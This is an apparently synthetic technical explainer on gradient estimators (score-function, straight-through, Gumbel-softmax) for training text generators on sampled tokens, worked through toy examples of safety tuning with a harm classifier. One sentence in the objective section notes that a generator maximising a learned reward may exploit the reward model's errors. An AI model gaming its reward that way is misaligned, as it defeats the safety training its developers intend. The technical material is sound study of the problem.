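# Gradient estimators for training text generators on discrete outputs, and their use in safety tuning

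## Why can ordinary backpropagation not train a generator on text it has sampled?

A gradient estimator approximates a derivative that is unavailable or takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their parameters, and the derivative of a score with respect to each parameter gives the direction of the adjustment. This is difficult for language models because their output consists of separate symbols, and one word cannot change gradually into another. The score-function estimator, used under several names for decades, works around this difficulty with statistics. Straight-through and related estimators instead replace the missing derivative with a substitute, called a surrogate gradient. Engineers use them to train networks with coarsely rounded weights, and researchers have also tried them for safety tuning, in which a harm classifier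 (a model that scores text for toxicity or unsafe content) supplies a signal meant to make harmful text rarer.

### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items or more. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A generator is a language model that produces text by drawing one token at random with these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. The choice is represented as a hard token, which is a vector with a 1 at the chosen token's position in the vocabulary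 and zeros everywhere else.

Gradient descent trains a network by moving each parameter a small step against the derivative of a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these derivatives. It treats the network as a chain of functions and applies the chain rule from the last function back to the first, multiplying their derivatives. If one function's derivative is zero, the product is zero too, so the gradient is zero for every parameter before that function.

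Ordinary pre-training avoids this problem because the text comes from a corpus. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. That probability is a smooth function of the logits, with no sampling step between them. The problem arises when the generator samples the text itself and the loss depends on what it sampled.

### The objective

Let y be a finished text, P(y) the probability that the generator produces it, and f(y) the harm classifier's score, high for harmful text. P(y) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, and it depends on the generator's parameters θ. Safety tuning of this kind aims to lower the true objective, the expected score of text sampled as hard tokens:

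E[f(y)] = Σ P(y) f(y), summed over all possible texts y.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) reverse the sign of the same quantity to make it a reward to maximise, and give a reward for non-offensiveness as their example. If the generator is given prompts, we average over those too.

A generator minimises this objective, taken alone, by putting all its probability on the lowest-scoring text, or by spreading it over several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect score would not prevent it, because the objective does not reward variety. They list translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen the milder form, a loss of fluency and diversity. A learned score brings a separate danger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement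 Learning* (2026) notes that a generator that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

The usual remedy for both is a penalty on the distance from a reference model, whose probabilities we can call Q(y). The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the loss becomes

E[f(y)] + β · KL(P, Q), where KL(P, Q) = E[log P(y) − log Q(y)].

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that tuning starts from, according to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). The logarithm of P(y) is a sum over tokens, so implementations can estimate the penalty token by token from differences in log-probability. The classifier's score normally arrives only once, at the end. The coefficient β sets how much reduction in harm justifies a given departure from the reference.

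Korbak and colleagues also solve the penalised problem exactly. In the notation used here, the best generator has P(y) proportional to Q(y) · exp(−f(y)/β). Any text the reference model could produce therefore keeps some probability, however harmful, as long as its score is finite. So a generator that still produces a little harmful text after tuning may already minimise the loss its trainers chose.

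### A derivative that is zero almost everywhere

The smallest possible case already contains the whole difficulty. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, built a toy problem to expose the ill effects of biased gradient estimators: a single random variable that is 0 or 1, with the squared distance to a target of 0.45 as its loss. Read it as a generator that writes one token from a vocabulary of two, harmless (z = 0) and harmful (z = 1). Let p be the probability of the harmful token, and let the loss be f(z) = (z − 0.45)². The harmless token then costs f(0) = 0.2025 and the harmful one f(1) = 0.3025, so the expected loss is

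(1 − p) · 0.2025 + p · 0.3025 = 0.2025 + 0.1p.

Its derivative with respect to p is 0.1 everywhere, and the best p is 0. The example omits a KL penalty for simplicity. A penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference model at p = 0.5 would move the best p to about 0.27.

Now try to get that 0.1 by backpropagation. If the generator always takes the token with the higher logit, what matters is the difference s between the harmful token's logit and the harmless one's. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, work through this case: as s varies, the choice stays the same, except for an abrupt jump at s = 0. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at it. (People often call such a choice "non-differentiable". Strictly, as Fan, Chi and colleagues (2022) remark in *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator*,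 it is differentiable almost everywhere, with a useless derivative.)

Sampling at random does not help. Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, write the random choice as a threshold on noise. They draw a number ω uniformly between 0 and 1, and output 1 if ω is at least 1 − p. Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.501. For 999 draws of ω in a thousand, the token and the loss stay the same. For the remaining one, the token changes from harmless to harmful and the loss rises by 0.1. Averaged over draws, the loss rises by 0.0001. Dividing this by the 0.001 change in p gives the correct derivative, 0.1.

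Backpropagation holds ω fixed and computes how an infinitesimal change in p would affect that one outcome. With probability one, the outcome does not change, so each sample gives a derivative of zero, and averaging over more samples still gives zero. The derivative of the expected outcome comes entirely from rare, large jumps, which backpropagation misses because it takes the limit before the average.

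The same break in the gradient occurs whenever a scoring function takes a sampled symbol as input. *Guided Discrete Diffusion for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) describes a chain from logits to a sampled symbol to a value function, in which the sampled symbol blocks the gradient. A neural classifier may be differentiable with respect to the token vectors it receives, but the gradient still cannot pass back through the sampling step to the logits.

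One could instead estimate the gradient by comparing samples drawn at p with samples drawn at p + ε. Arya and colleagues show that if the two sets are independent, the variance of the estimate grows as 1/ε², so a smaller step makes the estimate noisier. Each of the generator's billions of parameters would also need its own comparison.

### Why not compute the sum?

The true objective is smooth in the parameters even though no single sample is. Differentiating it term by term gives the exact gradient, Σ f(y) ∇P(y), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. This sum has only two terms in the two-token example, but it has too many to compute for text of ordinary length. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10⁴⁷⁰, and each would need its probability from the generator and its score from the classifier.

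Enumeration is the best method for small sets. Niculae and colleagues give the example of three binary variables, which take eight evaluations. They also recommend writing an exact version for testing, even when the real problem is far too large to enumerate. The two-token example serves as that test here because its exact gradient is known.

The sum also cannot be estimated by sampling as it stands. Averaging over texts drawn from the generator gives an estimate of sums of the form Σ P(y) f(y), for some function f, but the sum here has ∇P(y) in place of P(y).

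### The score-function estimator

A piece of school calculus repairs this. The derivative of log P is ∇P divided by P, so ∇P(y) = P(y) ∇log P(y). Substituting gives

Σ f(y) ∇P(y) = Σ P(y) f(y) ∇log P(y) = E[f(y) ∇log P(y)],

which is an average over the generator's own texts. The score-function estimator is what stands inside the last bracket, for one sampled text or averaged over several. The name comes from statistics, where ∇log P is called the score function (no relation to the classifier's score). The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces two other names, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE, to papers by Glynn in 1990 and Williams in 1992. The estimator is the basis of policy-gradient methods, including the PPO and GRPO algorithms common in language-model tuning.

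In practice, the generator samples a text and the classifier gives it a score. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the text's log-probability with its tokens held fixed, as it would for text from a corpus, and this gradient is multiplied by the score. Backpropagation never passes through the choice of a token or through the classifier, so the scoring function f need not be differentiable or even continuous, as *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) points out. A keyword filter or a human rating could therefore replace the classifier.

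One can include the KL penalty by adding β(log P(y) − log Q(y)) to f(y) and proceeding as before. The added term depends on θ, so differentiating it gives an extra term, β∇log P(y), but this averages to zero under P because probabilities always sum to 1.

In the two-token example with p = 0.5, the generator is equally likely to draw either token. If it draws the harmful token, the derivative of log p is 1/p = 2, and the estimate is 0.3025 × 2 = 0.605. If it draws the harmless token, the derivative of log(1 − p) is −2, and the estimate is 0.2025 × (−2) = −0.405. The mean of the estimates is 0.1, which equals the true gradient, and their standard deviation is 0.505.

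An estimator can be bad in two ways. Its bias is its average minus the true gradient, which is zero for the estimator above. Its variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. Here the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is five times the gradient, and half of all single estimates have the wrong sign. Plain backpropagation through the sampled token always returns 0, so its variance is zero and its bias is −0.1. Averaging more samples leaves bias unchanged and reduces variance only slowly. It takes about 2,550 samples to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.01, a tenth of the gradient.

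Part of this noise comes from the size of the loss, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) explains. Adding 10 to both losses in the example leaves the true gradient at 0.1 but changes the two estimates to 20.605 and −20.405. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the sampled token, from the loss before multiplying by ∇log P. This does not change the mean of the estimates, again because ∇log P averages to zero. In the original example, using the average loss of 0.2525 as the baseline gives an estimate of exactly 0.1 for both outcomes at p = 0.5, so the variance is zero.

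The average reward does not always work this well as a baseline. *ABC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, analyzes a problem with two actions, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 1. Subtracting the exact average gives a higher variance than using no baseline once the rewarded action has a probability above two thirds. At a probability of 0.9, the variance is 64 times as large, according to the paper's formulas.

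A bigger problem for safety tuning is that the estimator gets noisier as harmful output becomes rarer. Fan and colleagues trace its high variance to the factor 1/p, which is large for improbable tokens. At p = 0.01, a harmful token appears on average once in a hundred draws and gives an estimate of 30.25, while the other ninety-nine draws give about −0.2. The mean is still 0.1, but the standard deviation has grown to about 3. Subtracting the average loss reduces the standard deviation to about 1, which is still ten times the gradient. Most batches of a few dozen samples would contain no harmful token.

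Longer texts make the gradient estimate noisier, because a single score for the whole text multiplies the gradient of every token, including the many that had nothing to do with the harm. Arya and colleagues quantify this in a simple case, the number of heads in n coin flips. The derivative of the expected count with respect to the probability of heads is n, and the variance of the score-function estimate is of order n³, so the estimate's standard deviation grows relative to the derivative as the square root of n. This noise makes a surrogate gradient attractive, even if it introduces some bias.

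## How do straight-through and Gumbel-softmax estimators supply a gradient?

The straight-through estimator began with artificial neurons that are either on or off. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to train gates that switch off large parts of a network, so that each input uses only a small part of it. A gate saves computation only when its output is exactly 0, but a unit whose output jumps between 0 and 1 blocks backpropagation, just as a sampled token does. Their stochastic unit computes a number a from its inputs and outputs 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the sigmoid of a, and 0 otherwise.

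They compared four remedies. One was the score-function estimator for a single on-off unit. Two others redesigned the unit to have an ordinary derivative. The noisy rectifier adds noise to a and sets negative results to 0, and the "stochastic times smooth" unit multiplies a random 0 or 1 by a smooth number. The fourth, which they named straight-through, came from an online lecture that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2012. The unit outputs its hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the threshold as the identity function. Since the identity function's derivative is 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output passes unchanged to a.

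Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through estimator clearly biased, yet it did best in their experiment. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, using 2,000 gates that were each open about a tenth of the time. The straight-through network misclassified 1.39% of the test images, compared with 1.60% for gates with no randomness and 1.89% for the score-function version. The score-function version also needed a learning rate for its gates a hundred times smaller than for the rest of the network. Multiplying the straight-through gradient by the derivative of the sigmoid made the results worse. These results come from one small task, and the errors are reported without their spread over repeated runs.

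### One sampled token, forward and backward

A language model chooses from a whole vocabulary, so softmax takes the place of the sigmoid. Let y_hard be the hard token that the generator sampled, and y_soft the vector of its softmax probabilities. Software for automatic differentiation offers a stop-gradient function, sg, which returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Straight-through then takes a single line, which Fan and colleagues write out in an equivalent form:

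y = y_hard − sg(y_soft) + y_soft.

The last two terms cancel in value, so the classifier receives exactly y_hard. The first two terms contribute nothing to the derivative, so y has the same derivative as y_soft.

The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the generator draws the second token, y is (0, 1, 0) in the forward pass. The classifier multiplies y by its embedding table, which holds one list of numbers per token. This selects the second token's embedding, from which the classifier computes a harm score.

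In the backward pass, backpropagation through the classifier yields a derivative of the score for every entry of y, including the two entries that are 0. Suppose the derivatives are −0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Their average, weighted by the generator's probabilities, is about −0.07. The softmax derivative gives each logit its token's probability times the gap between that token's derivative and the average:

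- first token: 0.67 × (−0.5 + 0.07) ≈ −0.29
- second token: 0.24 × (1.0 + 0.07) ≈ 0.26
- third token: 0.09 × (0.2 + 0.07) ≈ 0.02

Ordinary backpropagation then uses these numbers to compute the gradient for the generator's parameters. A step against the gradient raises the first logit, lowers the second, and slightly lowers the third.

The generator drew neither the first nor the third token, yet both logits receive an update based on the classifier's response to those tokens. The score-function estimator uses only a single score for the sampled text. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, attribute the better performance of straight-through methods on harder problems to their use of a vector of derivatives instead of a single score.

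### The two-token example

In the two-token problem, the loss (z − 0.45)² has slope 2(z − 0.45). The straight-through estimator treats z as p, the probability of the harmful token, so it uses the slope at the sampled token as its estimate of the derivative with respect to p. The estimate is 1.1 if the generator draws the harmful token (z = 1) and −0.9 if it draws the harmless one (z = 0).

At p = 0.5 the two values average to 0.1, which is the true gradient. Their standard deviation is 1.0, about twice that of the score-function estimator without a baseline, so straight-through is not always the less noisy method. The straight-through average is 2p − 0.9, while the true gradient is 0.1 at every p, so the two match only at p = 0.5. Below p = 0.45 the average has the wrong sign. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of units. That is true of the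 slope of the unit itself, which is never negative, but the estimated gradient of the loss can have the wrong sign even in this example with only one unit.

Liu and colleagues explain where the values come from. One can write the exact gradient as a weighted sum of differences in score between pairs of tokens, f(i) − f(j). They prove that straight-through, on average, replaces each difference with a straight-line guess: the slope at token j, extended all the way to token i. For the two-token problem the real difference between harmful and harmless is 0.1. Extending the slope at the harmful token gives 1.1, and extending the slope at the harmless one gives −0.9. The guess would be exact if the score were a linear function of the token vector. (Their own estimator, ReinMax, uses the slopes at both ends.)

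### Sampling with Gumbel noise

Another approach smooths the sampling step. It starts from the Gumbel-max trick, an exact way of drawing a token. For each token i, the sampler draws a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g_i = −log(−log u_i), which has a Gumbel distribution. It adds g_i to the token's logit and picks the token with the largest sum. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

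This works because −log u_i behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs once per unit of time on average. Adding the logit and taking the largest sum is equivalent to multiplying the rate of token i's event by e^(logit) and choosing the token whose event happens first. The probability that a given token's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is its softmax probability.

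All the randomness now sits in noise that does not depend on the generator, and the token is a fixed function of the logits and the noise. Taking the largest sum (the argmax) is still a jump, however, and blocks the gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the argmax with a softmax:

y_i = exp((logit_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((logit_j + g_j)/τ).

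The result is a soft token, a vector of weights over the vocabulary. A model can take it as input by using the weights to average its token embeddings. The number τ is the relaxation temperature. Maddison, Mnih and Teh independently derived the same formula in *The Concrete Distribution*.

Suppose the uniform draws for the three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The noise values are then −0.48, 1.03 and 0.37, and the noisy logits are 1.52, 2.03 and 0.37, so the second token is selected. With τ = 1 the soft token is (0.34, 0.56, 0.11). With τ = 10 it is nearly uniform, at (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), and with τ = 0.1 it is almost hard, at (0.006, 0.994, 0.000). Dividing by τ preserves the order of the noisy logits, so the second entry is the largest in every case and the relaxation temperature never changes which token is selected. The sampling temperature can change the selected token because it divides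 the logits before the noise is added, which changes the probabilities of the generated text.

A low relaxation temperature τ brings the soft token close to real text but makes the gradient erratic, because a few samples contribute most of it. The derivative of the winning weight y with respect to its own logit is y(1 − y)/τ. In the example, this is about 0.25 at τ = 1, 0.06 at τ = 0.1 and 10⁻²⁰ at τ = 0.01. If the noise leaves two tokens nearly tied for first place, y is about 0.5, and the derivative is about 2.5 at τ = 0.1 and 25 at τ = 0.01.

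A high temperature gives low-variance gradients, but they are computed at mixtures of tokens rather than at real tokens. With a very high τ, the soft token in the two-token problem sits near the midpoint z = 0.5, where the loss is 0.0025. The better of the two real tokens has a loss of 0.2025.

Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature τ and lower it during training. In their image-generation experiments, τ began at 1 and fell exponentially to a minimum of 0.5, while on a second task a constant τ = 1 was enough. Niculae and colleagues warn against going much lower because the gradients vanish and numerical errors grow.

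### Combining the two

When the rest of the system accepts only discrete tokens, soft tokens are unsuitable. Jang and colleagues proposed straight-through Gumbel-softmax for this case. It uses the same formula as before, y = y_hard − sg(y_soft) + y_soft, but y_hard is now the one-hot vector for the token with the highest logit after Gumbel noise is added, and y_soft is the Gumbel-softmax vector computed from the same noise. The classifier receives a hard token sampled with the generator's own probabilities, whatever the value of τ.

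Without shared noise, as in the plain version, y_soft is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) whichever token the generator drew, so the backward pass gives the most weight to the first token even when the classifier received the second. With shared noise, the largest entry of y_soft always belongs to the sampled token. Fan and colleagues consider this consistency one reason the combined estimator works well, and they call the plain version naive because it ignores the randomness.

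In the two-token problem, lowering τ makes straight-through Gumbel-softmax less biased but noisier. At p = 0.5, the true gradient with respect to s, the difference between the two logits, is 0.1 × p(1 − p) = 0.025, and plain straight-through matches it on average. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax averages 0.0167 at τ = 1, which is a third too small. Lowering τ to 0.1 brings the average to 0.0248 but raises the standard deviation of single estimates from 0.18 to 0.65.

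Three set-ups are easy to confuse because a softmax can supply the derivative in all of them:

- **Soft tokens both ways.** The classifier receives the Gumbel-softmax vector, and backpropagation differentiates what the classifier actually computed. The gradient is unbiased for the expected score of soft tokens, as *The Concrete Distribution* explains, and biased for the true objective, which concerns hard ones.
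- **Hard forward, soft backward.** Both straight-through estimators for sampled tokens work this way. The classifier scores real text, and the mismatch lies in the derivative.
- **Deterministic argmax.** The generator takes the token with the highest logit, without noise, and the backward pass uses either the identity or the softmax derivative. Training then concerns the single most likely choice at each step. A harmful token with a probability of 0.49 against a harmless one at 0.51 would never reach the classifier.

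Niculae and colleagues interpret argmax with an identity derivative as supervised learning toward a constructed target. Subtracting the classifier's gradient from the hard token gives a vector that should score lower, which in the three-token trace is (0, 1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.0, 0.2) = (0.5, 0, −0.2). Using this vector as the "correct answer" in the perceptron loss, a simple supervised loss, gives exactly the straight-through update. The target need not be a token or even a valid blend of tokens, and here one of its weights is negative.

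The experiments do not settle which set-up is best. Jang and colleagues trained image models with categorical hidden variables on MNIST and always evaluated them with hard choices. On the generative task, the test loss was 101.5 with soft tokens in both the forward and backward passes, 107.8 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 110.9 with plain straight-through and 110.6 with the score-function estimator. Liu and colleagues also found that straight-through Gumbel-softmax did much better than plain straight-through on MNIST, with average training losses of 105.2 and 116.7. On ListOps, which tests parsing of nested lists of operations, their accuracies were 67.3% and 66.3%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Niculae and colleagues cite a comparison by Mihaylova and colleagues in which soft relaxations converged faster and depended less on the starting point, while straight-through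 methods were better at recovering the intended discrete structure.

### Separate temperatures for the two passes

A temperature can set both how random the token choice is in the forward pass and how the gradient spreads over the tokens in the backward pass. In *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, Shah, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a separate temperature for each pass. Their method samples a hard token from softmax(logits/τ_f) and multiplies the classifier's gradient by the derivative of softmax(logits/τ_b). It adds no Gumbel noise to the backward pass.

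They tested it on three tasks, none of them involving language:

| Task | Best τ_f | Best τ_b | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-neuron network, clothing images | 0.1 | 0.7 | 11% of neurons inactive at the end, against 47% for straight-through with one shared temperature and 60% for straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
| Autoencoder with 4 variables of 8 codes each, MNIST | 2.0 | 0.5 | about 7.9 of 8 codes in use; no rival method converged reliably |
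| Network of logic gates, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 2.0 | higher accuracy and more even use of the 16 gate types |

The best pair had unequal temperatures in every task, and the forward temperature was the larger one in only one task. Part of the advantage may come from searching more settings. On the first task, Shah and colleagues tried roughly two hundred pairs and kept the one with the best validation loss, whereas the shared-temperature method covers only the pairs in that grid with equal temperatures. Liu and colleagues had earlier sampled at a fixed temperature of 1 while varying the backward temperature. They found that plain straight-through worked best with backward temperatures of 1 or more, and straight-through Gumbel-softmax with 1 or less.

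A low τ_b strengthens the gradient only while the leading logits are close together. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the classifier derivatives used earlier, lowering τ_b from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the gradient's largest entry from 0.29 to about 0.0007. Shah and colleagues write that a low τ_b sends a strong gradient to the leading category and almost none to the others, but the softmax derivative cannot do that, because its entries always sum to zero over the vocabulary.

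For a text generator, τ_f also changes the objective. If a vocabulary has two tokens and the harmful one has a probability of 1% at a temperature of 1, the generator draws it about 9% of the time at τ_f = 2, so the classifier receives many more harmful examples. But the loss then averages over text sampled at a temperature of 2, and matches the true objective only if users will also get text sampled at that temperature. At τ_f = 0.1, the generator would almost never draw the harmful token during training.

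### What the classifier has to supply

| Method | What the classifier receives | What the method needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | sampled hard token | the score alone |
| Gumbel-softmax | soft token | its gradient at the soft token |
| Straight-through, with or without Gumbel noise | sampled hard token | its gradient at the hard token |
| Straight-through argmax | hard token with the highest logit | its gradient at the hard token |

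None of these methods needs second derivatives. All except the score-function estimator need a classifier that accepts blended token vectors and gives useful gradients for them, which excludes keyword filters and human ratings. Straight-through needs this even though its classifier only scores hard tokens, because the gradient at a hard token measures how the score would change if the input moved slightly towards a blend.

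Two classifiers can therefore give the same score to every possible text and still train a generator differently. For example, the losses (z − 0.45)² and 0.2025 + 0.1z are equal at both tokens, z = 0 and z = 1, so the true objective is the same. The straight-through estimator returns −0.9 or 1.1 for the first loss, depending on the sampled token, but 0.1 for every sample with the second. A classifier trained on ordinary text learns scores only for hard tokens, and its training examples do not directly determine the slopes between them.

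## When does training settle on the wrong optimum?

A biased gradient can still lead to the right optimum. For example, a generator with a single adjustable probability still reaches it if the estimate is twice as large as the true gradient but always has the right sign. Training goes wrong where the true gradient is nonzero but the average estimate is zero or points the opposite way. Whether this happens with the straight-through estimator depends on how the score varies between hard tokens.

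### The average straight-through update

Let e_i be the hard token with its 1 at position i, and π_i its probability. Let g_j be the vector of derivatives that backpropagation through the classifier returns after the classifier has read token j. The true gradient for one token is Σ_i f(e_i) ∇π_i. As with the score-function estimator, subtracting a baseline from every score changes nothing. Liu and colleagues subtract the expected score, Σ_j π_j f(e_j), which gives

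Σ_i Σ_j π_j [f(e_i) − f(e_j)] ∇π_i.

This is still exact. The approximation comes next, when the straight-line guess from token j replaces the difference in the brackets:

f(e_i) − f(e_j) ≈ g_j · (e_i − e_j).

The right-hand side is entry i of g_j minus entry j. In the earlier three-token trace, the generator drew the second token and the derivatives were −0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. The approximation then puts the first token's score 1.5 below the second's and the third's 0.8 below, although the classifier has read neither. Substituting it and splitting the sum gives

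Σ_j π_j g_j · Σ_i e_i ∇π_i − Σ_j π_j (g_j · e_j) Σ_i ∇π_i.

The second part vanishes because the gradients of the probabilities sum to zero. In the first part, Σ_i e_i ∇π_i is the gradient of the probability vector π, which leaves the average of g_j · ∇π over sampled tokens. Each g_j · ∇π is exactly the straight-through update. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) repeats the derivation and also concludes that straight-through is an unbiased estimator of a first-order approximation to the gradient.

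The result holds for a backward temperature of 1, which *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) gives as the typical setting for plain straight-through. At any other temperature, the derivative is that of a different softmax from the one that sampled the token. Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning this temperature cannot remove the bias of plain straight-through in the way it can for the Gumbel version.

All of the bias therefore comes from the linear approximation, so the average gradient is exact when the score is linear in the token vector. If the score is curved, the approximation is not guaranteed to be close. It is accurate for small steps, but two different one-hot token vectors are always √2 apart, however long training runs.

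### The two-token example

In the two-token problem, with its loss of (z − 0.45)², the straight-through estimate is 1.1 for the harmful token and −0.9 for the harmless one. It averages 2p − 0.9, whereas the true gradient is always 0.1. At p = 0.2 the average is −0.5, so gradient descent makes the harmful token more likely, with a step five times as large as the correct step in the other direction. The average is negative below p = 0.45 and positive above it, so training moves p towards 0.45 from either side. The expected loss there is 0.2475, compared with 0.2025 at the true optimum of p = 0, and the generator still emits the harmful token 45% of the time.

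A generator that starts out nearly safe becomes less safe. When the probability p of a harmful output is 0.01, an average of 99 in 100 draws are harmless, and each harmless draw gives −0.9, which raises p.

The function whose derivative is 2p − 0.9 is, up to a constant, (p − 0.45)². This is the loss of the average token, whereas the true objective is the average loss of the tokens. The two differ by the variance of z:

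E[(z − 0.45)²] = (p − 0.45)² + p(1 − p).

Straight-through drops the term p(1 − p), which penalises splitting probability between the tokens. In effect, it treats a 45% chance of a harmful token as a token that is 45% harmful, for which the loss would be zero. *MuProp* (2015), which proposes an unbiased alternative, notes more generally that straight-through resembles the gradient from passing averages through the network instead of samples.

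A KL penalty does not fix this. Suppose the reference model emits the harmful token 1% of the time and β is 0.1. The penalised true objective has its minimum at p ≈ 0.004. Training that uses the straight-through average in place of the true gradient, but computes the penalty's gradient exactly, settles at p ≈ 0.27.

Liu and colleagues trained 128 such variables at once, with the loss |z − 0.45| raised to the power 1.5, 2 or 3, and straight-through did poorly in all three cases. The same arithmetic predicts this:

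| Exponent | Slope at harmless token | Slope at harmful token | True difference in loss | Straight-through rests at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.01 | 1.11 | 0.106 | p ≈ 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 1.10 | 0.100 | p = 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.61 | 0.91 | 0.075 | p ≈ 0.40 |

The harmless token is the better one in every row, so the right answer is always p = 0.

The training curve need not look suspicious. A run that starts at p = 0.9 reports a loss that falls from 0.2925 to 0.2475 and then levels off. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) makes the point as a small theorem. If the true loss is strongly convex and a persistent bias shifts every gradient, the iteration converges normally, but to a point that is not the minimum. Gradient norms, parameter changes and a steady training loss cannot reveal the error. The theorem does not strictly cover a generator trained through a softmax, whose loss is not convex in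 the logits, but the two-token calculation gives the same outcome without it. (A run that starts at p = 0.2 does give itself away: the classifier reads real tokens, so the reported loss rises.)

### Gumbel-softmax on the same loss

In *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization over Discrete Distributions*, Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018) ran Gumbel-softmax on this loss, with soft tokens in both passes. Starting at p ≈ 0.993, near the wrong token, it did not reach p = 0 in 2,000 steps of 100 samples each. Its average gradient had the wrong sign over a large interval of p. Andriyash et al. attribute this to the derivative of the soft token, which overweights slopes near the more probable token. Close to p = 0, the more probable token is the harmless one, whose slope of −0.9 drives p up again.

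The failure also appears in the relaxed objective, which is the expected loss of soft tokens. Soft tokens can take values near 0.45, where the loss is almost zero. At p = 0.5 and a relaxation temperature τ of 0.5, their expected loss is about 0.145, well below the 0.2025 of the best real token, so the minimum of the relaxed objective is a mixture.

The bias shrinks as τ falls. On this loss, for τ below 1, the slope of the relaxed objective near p = 0 is a positive factor times (0.1 − τ), so training can settle on the harmless token only if τ is below 0.1, the difference between the two losses. A smaller difference would require a lower τ, which makes the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues lowered τ only to 0.5 in their image-generation runs.

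Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which scores hard tokens, needs a τ of about 0.07 or less near p = 0. As τ approaches zero, its average tends to the mean of the loss's slopes at the two tokens. For the squared loss this is (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1, the correct value. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues that the estimator's bias persists however low the temperature goes. The squared loss is an exception because the mean of a quadratic's slopes at the two tokens always equals the difference between its values there. With the cubed loss the limit is 0.15, twice the correct 0.075, but the sign is right. This fits another result from Liu and colleagues, in which straight-through Gumbel-softmax ended close to the best method for all three exponents.

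Negating the loss to give −(z − 0.45)² makes the harmful token the optimum and causes a different failure. Andriyash and colleagues started that run near z = 0, and Gumbel-softmax got stuck there. It also missed the minimum in both of their tests with a ten-valued variable, one with a convex loss and one with a concave loss.

### An update that is not the gradient of any suitable objective

On the squared loss, straight-through follows the gradient of the function (p − 0.45)², which equals the true loss at both hard tokens. This function is a valid continuous version of the discrete problem, but its minimum is in the wrong place. Le and Ngo (2026), in *AAC*, give an example where no such function exists.

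Their subject is route planning. A planner stores the distances from a few landmarks to every place on a map. The difference between a landmark's distances to two places is a lower bound on the length of the route between them, and the planner wants this bound to be high. In the example there are two candidate landmarks, with signed differences of 2 and −1. The bounds are the absolute values, 2 and 1, so the first landmark is better. With weight p on the first landmark and 1 − p on the second, the soft objective is

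|2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|.

At p = 0.4, 3p − 1 is 0.2, so the objective |3p − 1| rises with slope +3. Straight-through with a noise-free argmax selects the second landmark, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. This makes the value inside the bars −1, where the absolute value has slope −1. Multiplying by the derivative of 3p − 1 gives −3, so a maximisation step lowers p, away from the better landmark. The step goes the wrong way because the forward value and the derivative of the mixture come from different points and do not belong to the same function.

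The update is −3 for every p below 0.5 and +3 for every p above it, so it integrates to −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 from p = 0 to p = 1. But any function that matches the discrete objective at both endpoints must rise from 1 to 2. A function with this update as its derivative could only do that by jumping at p = 0.5, so no continuous extension of the discrete objective has this derivative.

Le and Ngo left out the noise to isolate the bias, but the bias remains when the landmark is sampled. The average update becomes 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, which still integrates to zero over p from 0 to 1, while the true gradient is 1 everywhere. If p starts below 0.5, training moves toward the worse landmark and stays there. For any choice between two options, the average update integrates to the mean of the slopes at the two ends, so it can be the derivative of a continuous extension only if that mean equals the true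 difference in score.

In the full problem, Le and Ngo prove that the best soft solution is no better than the best discrete one, so the relaxation doesn't change the optimal value. Yet across 19 combinations of map and memory budget, training with the Gumbel version of straight-through reached on average only 95.1% of the objective value that a simple greedy search found. Landmarks chosen only for being far apart, with no training, reached 98.8%. The methods also differ in how they represent and round a selection, so the gradient estimator may not be the only cause of the shortfall.

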